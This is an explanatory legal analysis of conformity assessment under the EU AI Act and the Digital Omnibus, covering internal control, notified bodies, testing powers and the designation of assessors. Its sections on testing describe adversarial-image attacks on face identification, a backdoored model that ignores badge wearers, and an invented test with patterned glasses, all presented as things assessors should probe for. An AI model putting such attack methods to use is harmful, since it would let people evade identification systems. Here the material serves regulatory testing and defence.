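Makers of medical devices, lifts and other regulated products have to satisfy both the AI Act and their own product law, each with its own standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, is meant to reduce the overlap. Under a new paragraph in Article 40(2), the Commission must ask the standards bodies "without undue delay" for documents that help companies comply with both laws at once. A device maker might then follow one risk management standard that covers patient injury, bias and cyberattacks, and run one set of tests for both laws.

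Lawmakers hoped this would cut duplicate testing, paperwork and reporting, especially for smaller firms. However, the Commission must ask only for "standardisation deliverables", a term that also covers documents with less legal weight, and for harmonised standards "as appropriate". A technical report, for example, could help an engineer combine the two sets of rules but would give no presumption of conformity.

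The order of work is a bigger problem. Recital 21 expects the joint documents to build on harmonised standards that already have references under the AI Act and the product laws. For the AI Act, only EN 18286, on quality management, qualifies so far. Quality management is a sensible place to begin, because Article 17(3) already lets companies add the AI Act's requirements to an existing quality system. Joint standards for robustness or cybersecurity have to wait for the general ones, and JTC 21's experts would probably have to help with both. The Annex I duties begin in August 2028, so many product makers may have to combine the two sets of rules themselves and adjust to a joint standard later.

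## When an outside assessor is compulsory

Most Annex III systems never need an outside assessor. Providers of recruitment tools, credit-scoring systems and exam-grading software assess their own products, even where no harmonised standards exist. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as face identification, can need a notified body, and their providers can avoid one by fully applying harmonised standards once these exist. For Annex I systems, whether an outside assessor is compulsory depends on the law that covers the product.

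### The routes in Article 43

The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* page contains several routes, which a provider can work through in this order.

1. If a product law in Section A of Annex I covers the high-risk system, the provider follows the procedure in that law, even if the system's use also appears in Annex III.
2. If the system falls under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, from critical infrastructure to justice and democratic processes, the provider uses internal control, which means that it assesses the system alone.
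3. If the system falls under point 1, biometrics, and the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the provider chooses between internal control and a notified body.
4. If the system falls under point 1 and there are no such standards or specifications, or the provider has not fully applied them, a notified body is compulsory.

Point 1 covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics, or recognise emotions from biometric data. It leaves out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo.

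Article 43 does not specify what happens when standards exist for only some of the requirements, which is likely to be the case for a while. EN 18286 does not cover the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so following it does not allow a provider to use internal control. If the standards for risk management and cybersecurity arrive next but the one for accuracy and robustness is late, the safer reading is that a provider of face identification still needs a notified body, although it could argue that it has applied every available standard. On this reading, the option of internal control depends on using standards to demonstrate compliance with the requirements as a whole. Article 43 splits the assessment only when the Commission references a standard with a restriction, in which case the provider needs a notified body just for the restricted part.

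Providers under points 2 to 8 must use the internal control procedure. They can pay for an independent opinion, and some customers may insist on one, but it does not replace that procedure.

### What a provider does under internal control

Internal control is short enough to fit on half a page. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page, the provider makes three checks.

- It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
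- It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.
- It verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring planned for after sale, match the documentation.

The maker of the hypothetical CV-ranking tool would confirm that its testing and monitoring procedures are in place. It would read the whole file on the tool, including the failed bias test and the retest, and check that its engineers built what the file describes. Annex VI does not require new tests or a reviewer who did not work on the product. A careful company would use such a reviewer anyway, because people are bad at finding faults in their own work.

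The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and registers most Annex III systems in the EU database. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. No authority approves the documentation before sale, and the provider has to show it to one only if asked.

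Internal control also involves no routine outside follow-up. A notified body that approves a quality management system must keep it under surveillance, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* page shows. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VI has no equivalent. They work at the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of certification firms and laboratories. A provider under internal control must still monitor its system and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

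### Products with AI inside

For Annex I systems, the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment that the product law already prescribes. EU product law draws on eight standard assessment procedures, lettered A to H, which range from the manufacturer's own checks to an audit of its entire quality system. Jacobs and colleagues found all eight in use among the laws in Section A, which then still included machinery.

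Some product laws, such as those on toys, let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The Digital Omnibus confirms that this option survives when the product contains a high-risk AI system, and that an AI safety component does not by itself force a product into third-party assessment. But the manufacturer may use the option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These do not exist yet, so for now a toy maker that adds a high-risk AI component will need a notified body that it could otherwise have avoided.

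A manufacturer with this option might also claim that its AI is not high-risk, because AI in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues rejected this reading because it would leave the rule on AI standards with nothing to apply to. Recital 20 of the Omnibus supports them. It refers to makers of products with embedded high-risk AI who rely on harmonised standards, and no such makers could exist under the rejected reading.

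What the notified body examines has also changed. Some product procedures cover only the product, not the company behind it. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so the assessor also needs to know how the provider handles unexpected behaviour. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have added an assessment of the quality management system but removed the provisions on examining the AI system's documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products could then pass without anyone assessing the AI system itself. The final Article 43(3) requires both the quality management assessment and the documentation examination, and adds surveillance of the quality system.

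The drafting is awkward for manufacturers that use the standards-based option, because the added provisions come from Annex VII, which is written for assessments by a notified body. Lawmakers presumably meant these provisions to apply only where a notified body is already involved, which would avoid a contradiction.

Custom-made medical devices, which are made to a prescription for one patient, are a more serious problem. Medical device law exempts them from third-party assessment, except for implants in the highest risk class. AI in the exempt devices therefore does not become high-risk through the product route, so its maker avoids the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 as well as the outside assessor. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction, but the Omnibus did not change it.

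The Omnibus settled which procedure applies when a system falls under both annexes. A medical device that recognises patients' emotions, for example, follows the medical device procedure and does not need a second assessment as a biometric system. But a wireless speaker that recognises emotions falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which generally lets manufacturers assess safety themselves. Read literally, the new rule would exempt this speaker from the notified body assessment that other emotion recognition systems need when there are no standards. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, since they described the rule as a clarification, but the wording does not prevent it.

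### When a public authority is the assessor

A provider that needs a notified body under Annex VII can normally choose any of them. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, each member state must give this role to a data protection authority or to another authority designated under the same conditions. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor has this role.

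This covers only some police technology. Software that evaluates the reliability of evidence falls under point 6 of Annex III, so its provider uses internal control and the authority has no role before sale. Even a company that sells face identification to the police may choose internal control once standards exist and it has applied them fully.

Using a public authority keeps sensitive police methods away from commercial assessors and removes the worry that an assessor will go easy on a paying customer. However, the same authority supervises the system afterwards, so if people complain about wrongful stops, it may have to investigate a system it approved. Data protection authorities also have more expertise in law than in measuring the error rate of a face-matching algorithm, so many would have to hire or borrow technical staff.

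### Systems under the AI Office

The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible, under Article 75(1e), for assessing and testing the systems it oversees before they are sold, if they need third-party assessment. These systems include those built on a provider's own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can immediately withdraw it from one that performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

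In practice, the requirement for an assessment by the Office mostly affects biometric systems. Other Annex III systems use internal control, and the Office does not supervise systems related to Annex I products merely because the provider also made the underlying model. A provider that validly chooses internal control for a biometric system does not need the Office's assessment either.

The arrangement's one clear advantage is that the provider applies to the Commission and so cannot choose the most lenient assessor, although its money still goes to the firm that assesses it.

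Article 75(1e) is hard to reconcile with the rule on police systems. Suppose a company builds face identification on its own general-purpose model and sells it to a police force. Under Article 43, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, but under Article 75(1e), the Commission entrusts the assessment to designated notified bodies. The exceptions to the Office's powers mention systems that law enforcement authorities provide, not those they buy. Perhaps the Commission could entrust the work to the market surveillance authority, but neither article provides for this.

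### The Cyber Resilience Act

Many high-risk AI systems also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected hardware and software. A system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it complies with that law and meets three conditions, which Article 42(3) of the AI Act now incorporates.

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
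- The manufacturer's processes, including those for handling vulnerabilities, meet that law's requirements too.
- The manufacturer's declaration of conformity under that law demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Because of the third condition, this route saves a manufacturer a second set of paperwork more than it saves security work. Encryption and regular updates alone are not enough, since Article 15 also covers poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so their makers cannot use this route.

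The AI Act's procedure normally also covers the cybersecurity part of the assessment. But if a product that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical" would use internal control under the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures apply to its cybersecurity.

| Class of product | When the manufacturer needs more than its own assessment |
|---|---|
| Important, class I | When suitable standards, specifications or certification schemes do not exist, or the manufacturer has not fully applied them |
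| Important, class II | Always: either a notified body or a European cybersecurity certificate |
| Critical | Always: a European certificate where the Commission requires one, otherwise the class II options |

Makers of important products that are free and open-source software can still assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

A product's core function determines its class. Password managers are on the list of important products, but a CV-ranking tool does not become an important product because it contains one. An AI system that manages the network of critical digital infrastructure is more likely to be an important product, because network management systems are in class I. It could also fall under point 2 of Annex III, which requires internal control. Without suitable security standards, an outside body would have to examine the system's cybersecurity, while the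 provider alone would judge its accuracy and robustness. Recital 78, included in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* page, confirms this division.

### Five cases

These invented cases show how the rules work together.

| System | Category | Route |
|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | Annex III, point 4 | Internal control, with or without standards |
| Remote face identification, no standards | Annex III, point 1 | Notified body compulsory |
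| Remote face identification, standards fully applied | Annex III, point 1 | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Imaging software that looks for tumours | Medical device law | Notified body compulsory |
| Emotion recognition on the provider's own general-purpose model, no standards | Annex III, point 1, under the AI Office | Notified body compulsory, acting for the Commission |

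The provider of the CV-ranking tool assesses it under internal control, even though the tool's scores come from another firm's language model. If the provider had also built that general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the tool would still not need an outside assessment before sale.

Suppose a provider sells a stadium a face identification system that compares spectators with photos of banned fans. As of December 2026, there are no standards that would let the provider avoid using a notified body once the duties begin. If such standards become available and the provider applies them fully, it can assess the system's conformity itself, even if the error rate is unchanged. The provider would also have to check the Cyber Resilience Act, which lists biometric readers for access control as important products. If the buyer were a police force and there were no standards,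 the market surveillance authority would act as the notified body.

The imaging software would need an outside assessor even if a full set of AI standards existed. Medical device law puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, and a notified body must assess devices in those classes. That assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The standards would make it easier for the manufacturer to prove compliance.

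The emotion recognition system monitors customers' calls to a call centre and alerts staff when a caller is getting angry. (The Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.) The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body. If the provider had built the system on another company's model, it would have hired a notified body itself, unless the system was part of a very large online platform.

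### Should providers assess themselves?

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission considered it reasonable to combine internal checks before sale with strong enforcement afterwards, because AI was changing quickly and expertise in auditing it was only just building up. Recital 125, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, similarly states that professional certifiers have experience in product safety, while the risks of stand-alone AI systems are of a different kind. EU product law also has a long-standing principle that manufacturers are best placed to assess their products because they know in detail how they designed and made them.

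A company that knows its product well can find faults more easily, but it may still be unwilling to act on them. The maker of the CV tool sets its own pass mark and loses money if the tool fails. In their 2021 joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for third-party assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule. Jacobs and colleagues object in particular that internal control involves only one check of the quality system, although many AI systems change in use.

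Scarce expertise was a fair reason to limit outside assessment in 2021, but it justifies only a temporary limit. The recital itself applies the limit "at least in an initial phase". Scarce expertise also does not explain why a biometric provider should be able to drop the outside assessor as soon as standards exist. If the standards let the provider set the thresholds, they are a poor substitute for an outsider's judgement.

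New York City provides some evidence of how such rules work. Since July 2023, it has enforced a law requiring employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

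The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, and some may not have used any such tool. The researchers' main complaint is that an outsider cannot tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law.

The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

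New York requires an outside audit of hiring tools and the AI Act does not, so New York's experience is weak evidence of whether companies assess themselves honestly. It is more relevant to the strong enforcement that the Commission pairs with self-assessment. Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, so authorities that wait for complaints will miss most problems. The EU law is better designed in one respect, because a provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must register the system.

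The Commission reported in 2017 that 32% of the toys, 58% of the electronics and 40% of the personal protective equipment that authorities inspected failed to meet EU rules on safety or consumer information. These rates reflect poorly on self-assessment, which manufacturers use for most toys and electronics, but protective equipment failed more often than toys even though most types of it need a notified body. Inspectors also tend to pick products they already suspect, and some failures were only missing information, so the rates for all products on sale were probably lower.

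Outside assessors can also miss deliberate fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was responsible for checking its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the assessor visited eight times, always with notice, and never inspected the business records or the implants. Some scholars also distrust the whole model because companies pay the bodies that assess them.

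None of this evidence compares similar AI systems with and without an outside assessor, so it cannot settle the question. It suggests that an assessor helps only if it tests the product and can make unannounced visits, and that self-assessment needs authorities that actively look for problems. The case for an outside assessor seems strongest for systems like the CV tool, where the people harmed seldom find out. The employer paying for the tool will notice if it recommends poor candidates, but has little reason to complain about good candidates it hides because the employer never sees them.

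Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend notified-body assessment to points 2 to 8 of Annex III by delegated act, without a new law. It must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It can also extend only parts of the procedure, for example by requiring a notified body to review the technical documentation and bias tests of recruitment tools without auditing each provider's entire quality system. As a first step, this would cost less than full assessment and would use scarce assessors where self-assessment is least convincing.

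## What a notified body examines and tests

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. It has to test the system itself only if the provider's own tests do not satisfy it. Independent testing of robustness and security is therefore possible in any assessment but not routine. Jacobs and colleagues note that the procedure largely mirrors module H1, an EU product law procedure that combines an audit of the manufacturer's whole quality system with an examination of the product's design.

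### The application and the quality system

According to the European Commission's text of Annex VII, the provider files two applications. The first, for the quality management system, lists every AI system the quality system covers, includes the technical documentation for each, and describes how the provider keeps the quality system effective. The second is for the particular AI system the provider wants to sell.

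In both, the provider declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and keep the most favourable answer. It also cannot easily hide a refusal, because notified bodies must tell one another about the certificates and approvals they refuse. But they have no express duty to report applications withdrawn before a decision. A provider that expected a refusal could therefore withdraw, revise its documents enough that the application was no longer "the same", and try another body.

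The body then decides whether the quality system meets Article 17 and gives the provider its reasons. AESIA's (2025) guide to conformity assessment lists 13 elements that the provider must have documented. A provider that follows EN 18286 probably benefits from a presumption of conformity with Article 17, so the body would have to identify a specific shortcoming. An assessor might trace one past fault through the company's records to see who received the report, who decided what to do, and when the fix reached customers. This can show that nobody is responsible for security reports, but it provides little evidence of how easily an attacker could fool the system.

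After approval, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change to the quality system or to the list of AI systems it covers. The body then decides whether the approval still holds or it has to reassess the quality system.

### The technical documentation as evidence

The notified body's main evidence is the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its minimum contents, most of which an assessor can check.

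| What the file must contain | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, software versions, hardware and instructions for use | Whether the provider tested the product it is selling |
| Design choices, trade-offs and pre-trained components from other firms | Where the provider relied on someone else's work |
| Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | Whether the data fit the people the system will affect |
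| Test procedures, metrics and logs, with all test reports dated and signed | Whether the tests support the provider's claims |
| Overall accuracy, accuracy for specific groups and known limitations | Whether a good average hides a weak result |
| Risk management, cybersecurity measures and the plan for monitoring after sale | Whether a measure addresses each serious risk |

The requirement to include "all test reports" is useful because, read literally, it covers failed tests too. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must instead describe in detail how it meets each requirement.

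Annex IV gives much less detail on security. The item on cybersecurity reads only "cybersecurity measures put in place", so a provider could list encryption and passwords without mentioning attacks on the model. The item on testing partly fills this gap by covering metrics for compliance with the other requirements. But Annex IV does not specify which attacks to try or who should try them, or require the provider to hand over the model.

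The file must include a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the requirements. The provider has to submit the file before the notified body has decided whether the system meets them, so a draft declaration is presumably enough.

Smaller firms may give the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown that category. The European Commission's *Article 11* page confirms that notified bodies must accept the form. They can still ask for the evidence behind any entry. AESIA adds that notified bodies should reduce their fees for small firms in proportion to the firms' size.

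### Data and tests

Under point 4.3 of Annex VII, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for its work. The provider can give access remotely, so sensitive data such as face images can stay on its servers. Inspecting the data can reveal problems that a description would miss, such as wrong labels or pictures of the same person in both the training and test sets. This overlap makes a system look more accurate than it is.

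Under point 4.4, a notified body examining the file may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate".

"Shall" makes this a duty, but the duty depends on the body's own judgement. Annex VII does not define a satisfactory test, set a minimum number of trials or list attacks that every assessor must attempt, and "as appropriate" gives the body further discretion. A body that is easily satisfied never has to run its own tests, and the providers who pay it are unlikely to object.

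A notified body must tell its notifying authority, on request, which assessment activities it has performed. This provides a modest check, since an authority that asked could notice that a body had certified dozens of systems without testing any.

Article 75(1e) uses different wording for biometric systems that the AI Office oversees, making the Office responsible for "conformity assessments and tests". This probably creates no separate duty to test, because it refers to assessments under Article 43, which in turn refers to Annex VII. The mention of tests could still suggest that testing is a normal part of the work, and the Commission could ask the bodies it appoints to test every system.

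### What assessors can find with different levels of access

An assessor who reads only the provider's documents can find missing tests, unsuitable metrics and test data that do not resemble real use. The documents can also reveal what no experiment on the finished system would, such as where the training data came from. But reading them will not uncover a weakness that the provider never looked for.

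An assessor who can submit inputs and see the outputs can measure error rates, compare them across groups of people, and test the system on blurred or badly lit images. This access is enough to check most of what Article 15 requires on accuracy and accidental faults. Annex VII does not expressly grant access to the running system, but a notified body could hardly carry out its own tests without it.

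Testing can also expose security weaknesses, but finding them may take many attempts, as in the competition that Zou and colleagues described. Two assessors working for a fortnight could make relatively few attempts, so finding no weakness would be little evidence that the system is secure.

Access to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, makes the search for an image that fools the system much more efficient. A colour image of a face measuring 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. To learn how each value affects the system's match score by changing one at a time and submitting the altered images, a tester needs about 37,600 queries, or roughly an hour at ten queries a second. The result guides only one small step of the search, and an attack may take dozens of steps. With the parameters, one backward calculation through the network gives the same information in a fraction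 of a second. Cleverer methods that work without the parameters need far fewer queries, but their estimates are rougher, and they work less well if the system shows only "match" or "no match" instead of a score.

Access to a model's parameters may also help an assessor detect model poisoning. Suppose a provider downloads a face recognition model that someone has secretly trained to ignore anyone wearing a certain badge. Ordinary test images would almost never include the badge, and the provider's own data would not reveal the problem, because another firm trained the model. An assessor with the parameters can search them for signs of tampering, although no method reliably finds a well-hidden trigger.

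### The model as a last resort

Point 4.5 gives the notified body access to the model, including its relevant parameters, only if the access is necessary to assess conformity, the body has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and found them insufficient, and it gives reasons for its request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

Companies have a fair reason to want such limits, since a trained model may be their most valuable asset and every copy is another opportunity for theft. The notified body must keep what it learns confidential, but hackers could still steal the model from it.

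Late access to the model weakens the procedure for testing resistance to deliberate attacks, because a defence that looks strong at first can fail once attackers adapt to it, as Nasr and colleagues found. It should rarely matter for testing accuracy or resistance to accidental faults. A notified body could ask for the parameters early, arguing that queries alone can never establish how a system performs in the worst case. The provider could answer that another month of queries is a reasonable means that the body has not yet exhausted, and the Act's wording favours the provider.

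A notified body could get much of the benefit of direct access to the parameters by requiring the provider, under point 4.4, to run an attack that uses them. The assessor would choose the method and watch the test, and the model would stay on the provider's computers. The assessor would have to understand the attack well enough to notice if the provider wasn't making a serious attempt.

None of this helps if another firm hosts the model and the provider therefore does not have the parameters. The written agreement with the supplier under Article 25(4) should therefore cover access for both the provider and the notified body.

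### Certificate, refusal and appeal

If the system meets the requirements, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions on the certificate's validity. The body's identification number then follows the CE marking and must also appear in any advertising that mentions the marking, according to Osborne Clarke's text of Article 48. The certificate does not protect the provider from claims for compensation. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a system that has passed its assessment may still fail to meet every mandatory safety requirement.

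A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. The provider can apply to extend it for further periods up to the same limit, each after a reassessment. If the notified body later finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give reasons for its decision.

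If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain in detail why. If the training data fall short, the refusal must explain what was wrong with them, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Annex VII does not specify whether the provider must retrain from scratch or may continue training the existing model on better data. For a large model, the difference in cost could be enormous.

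After any refusal, the provider can appeal or apply again. AESIA advises that a new application requires changes to the system or to the documentation that demonstrates its conformity. The Act requires an appeal procedure but does not specify who may appeal, who hears the appeal, or how quickly. The procedure also covers certificates that a body has issued, so a person whom the system misidentifies might try to challenge one, but lawmakers may have had in mind only a provider that objects to its conditions.

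In exceptional cases, a system can go into use before its assessment is complete. Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may authorise this for a limited period for reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, which is hard to do before the assessment is finished. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and request authorisation during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results. For Annex I products, only the exceptions in their own product laws apply.

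### Audits after the certificate

The notified body must periodically audit the provider to check that it still follows its approved quality system, and must give it a report on each audit. The provider must let the body into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems. Under point 5.3, the body may also run additional tests on systems that it or another body has certified. Unlike under point 4.4, it may do this even if it is satisfied with the provider's tests. These additional tests are optional, so a body could audit a provider for four years without testing its system again.

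Annex VII does not specify how often the periodic audits must take place. According to AESIA, notified bodies for medical devices make follow-up visits every year and also arrive unannounced. The AI Act does not require unannounced visits, but its rule on access to premises does not prohibit them. In the breast implant scandal, the assessor always gave notice of its visits, so a notified body would be wise to reserve the right to make unannounced ones in its contract.

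An audit is also a good opportunity to repeat security tests. A face identification system that resisted every known attack in 2028 may fail against a method published in 2029, even if the provider has not changed it.

### How much of Annex VII applies to products

For AI in products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, the notified body follows the procedure in the relevant product law and also applies parts of Annex VII. The Omnibus amended Article 43(3) so that more of Annex VII applies.

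| Part of Annex VII | Does it apply to Annex I systems? |
|---|---|
| Point 3: assessment of the quality system | Yes, added by the Omnibus |
| Points 4.1 and 4.2: separate application for the technical documentation | No |
| Points 4.3 to 4.5: access to data, tests and access to the model | Yes |
| Point 4.6: certificate and refusal | Only the rule on retraining |
| Point 4.7: changes to a certified system | No |
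| Point 5: audits and further tests | Yes, added by the Omnibus |

A medical device maker can submit one set of technical documentation for both the AI Act and EU medical device law. The assessor has the same power to test the AI as it has for a biometric system, under the same condition.

The new reference to point 5 is harder to apply. Notified bodies can run tests during audits only on systems with a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, and the paragraph under which they issue that certificate does not apply to Annex I systems. On a literal reading, the body must audit the device maker's quality system but has no power under the AI Act to retest the AI. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, since Article 44 sets a maximum validity for certificates covering Annex I systems, which suggests they expected such certificates to exist. Product law may also give the body testing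 powers.

### An invented example: face identification at a stadium

The provider of the stadium system that looks for banned fans needs a notified body because it has no harmonised standards to apply. On a match day, the system compares 40,000 spectators with photos of 500 banned fans (all figures here are invented), and stewards stop anyone it flags. Data protection law determines separately whether the stadium may do this.

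The assessor approves the quality system and then examines the test reports. The company tested the system on 20,000 people who were not on the list, and it wrongly flagged 10 of them, or 0.05%. That is below the company's limit of 0.1% and would mean about 20 false alerts in a full stadium. But only 600 of the 20,000 people had dark skin. Although the system flagged none of them, the sample is so small that the true rate for this group could be as high as 0.5%.

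The assessor therefore requires a larger test. Among 6,000 more people with dark skin, the system wrongly flags 18, or 0.3%, about six times the rate for everyone else in the original test. The company had not hidden anything. Even with a true rate of 0.3%, a test of 600 people had a one-in-six chance of producing no false alerts.

Next, the assessor asks for remote access to the training data. People with dark skin appear in 3% of the images, although they make up a fifth of the spectators at the stadiums where the company plans to sell. The assessor concludes that the data are not sufficiently representative and refuses the certificate. The company could have reduced false alerts by requiring a closer match, but that would not have fixed the training data. The company collects more images, retrains the system and applies again. The new version wrongly flags 5 of 12,000 new people with dark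 skin, which supports a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

The security evidence is weaker. The company has a penetration test of its servers and a short report on two engineers who spent a day holding printed photos up to a camera. The assessor asks for a test in which the attackers adapt to the system. The company only repeats the photo test with more photos. This does not satisfy the assessor, so the notified body has to test the system itself.

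Twenty testers play banned fans and walk past the camera ten times each. In ordinary clothes, they trigger an alert on 192 of 200 passes, or 96%. The testers then spend two weeks designing patterned glasses, using only the system's alerts as feedback, and the alert rate falls to 62%. The assessor also has the company calculate a pattern from the model's parameters, on its own computers and under supervision, and glasses with that pattern lower the rate to 31%. Testing by queries alone would have made the system look twice as resistant as it was. The assessor got the more accurate figure without invoking point 4.5.

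The company changes the system so that it also alerts stewards to faces partly covered by patterned objects. The testers adapt their glasses again, and 86% of passes trigger an alert. The body issues a four-year certificate on condition that a steward checks every alert in person and the stadium continues to check tickets. Another body might have judged 86% too low, or accepted the report on the printed photos and never discovered the problem.

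### Evidence from pilots and other products

No provider has yet had to go through Annex VII, so the evidence on how it will work in practice is indirect. AESIA wrote its guide with the Spanish pilot's participants, possible future authorities and technical advisers, but the guide is a manual and contains no trial results. It also predates the Omnibus and describes the older, narrower rules for products. One of its two running examples is a system that records employees' attendance by biometric recognition. Such a system would not need a notified body if it only confirmed employees' claimed identities.

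An assessor could take ready-made questions from the checklist that Punzi and colleagues compiled for recruitment tools. Notified bodies must take reports from regulatory sandboxes into account, to help speed up the assessment.

The guide reports that medical devices in Spain have taken about 6 to 12 months on average to go from application to approval, and that recent cases under the newer device rules have taken up to 18. The notified body often rejects an application at the start because it can already tell that the product would fail. If biometric systems take as long, a provider that wants a certificate by 2 December 2027 would have to apply by June 2027 for a 6-month assessment, or by June 2026 for an 18-month one.

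## Who may act as a notified body, and whether there are enough

A provider that needs a certificate by December 2027 must get it from a notified body. Firms that test and certify products, which EU law calls conformity assessment bodies, become notified bodies only after a public authority has vetted them and reported them to the Commission. The rules for this, in Articles 28 to 39, have applied since August 2025. By June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had named all the authorities the Act requires.

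### From application to designation

*Article 28*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor these firms. The procedure has five steps.

1. The firm applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. *Application of a Conformity Assessment Body for Notification*, an early text of what is now Article 29, asks for a description of the firm's assessment work, the AI systems it claims to be competent for, and an accreditation certificate if it has one.
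2. The authority checks the firm against the requirements in Article 31.
3. If the firm passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and specifies which kinds of AI system the firm may assess.
4. The Commission and the other states can object. They have two weeks if the firm has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence, as the text on activeMind.legal shows. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides.
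5. If nobody objects, the firm can start work. The Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list, which must show what each body may assess, according to DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*.

Accreditation is a national accreditation body's statement that a firm meets a technical standard for its kind of work. It is optional, but it shortens the wait. According to Jacobs and colleagues, neither the EU nor the member states have fixed which standard applies to Annex VII assessments. The European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because Annex VII covers the product's documentation as well as the quality system. Jacobs and colleagues, who work in accreditation, consider this a good fit. But certifiers of organic food use the same standard, so whether accreditation excludes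 firms that cannot attack an AI model depends on the extra criteria each accreditation body applies.

The notifying authority continues to supervise a notified body after designating it. Under Article 36, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation if the body no longer meets the requirements, and the body must tell its customers within ten days. After a withdrawal, a certificate can stay valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes over responsibility for it. Finding another body could be hard in a field with only one or two. The Commission can also investigate a body, and can withdraw its designation if the member state fails to act.

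Notifying authorities also have conflict-of-interest rules. They may not sell assessments or consultancy, and the officials who assess a firm may not also decide whether to notify it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 28 AI Act Notifying authorities*. However, these rules do not stop a country from making its notifying authority responsible for policing products already on sale. Cyprus has done so, and the German and Dutch drafts would too. If such an authority finds a dangerous system on the market, it may have to admit that it approved a poor assessor.

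### What Article 31 requires

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* gives the full list of requirements. These are the main ones.

- The body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system.
- The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. Nor may they do anything that might compromise their judgement, which the article applies particularly to consultancy.
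- It must always have enough technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff with experience of the relevant AI systems and data.
- It must keep what it learns confidential and meet suitable cybersecurity requirements itself.
- It must carry liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment directly.

Under the consultancy rule, an assessor can tell the maker of a face identification system why the system failed a bias test, but cannot design the fix and then certify the result. It is less clear whether a body notified only for biometrics could advise the maker of a recruitment tool. The rule concerns conflicts with the activities "for which they are notified", which for this body would not include assessing recruitment tools, but the same paragraph also bans notified bodies in general from involvement in developing high-risk systems.

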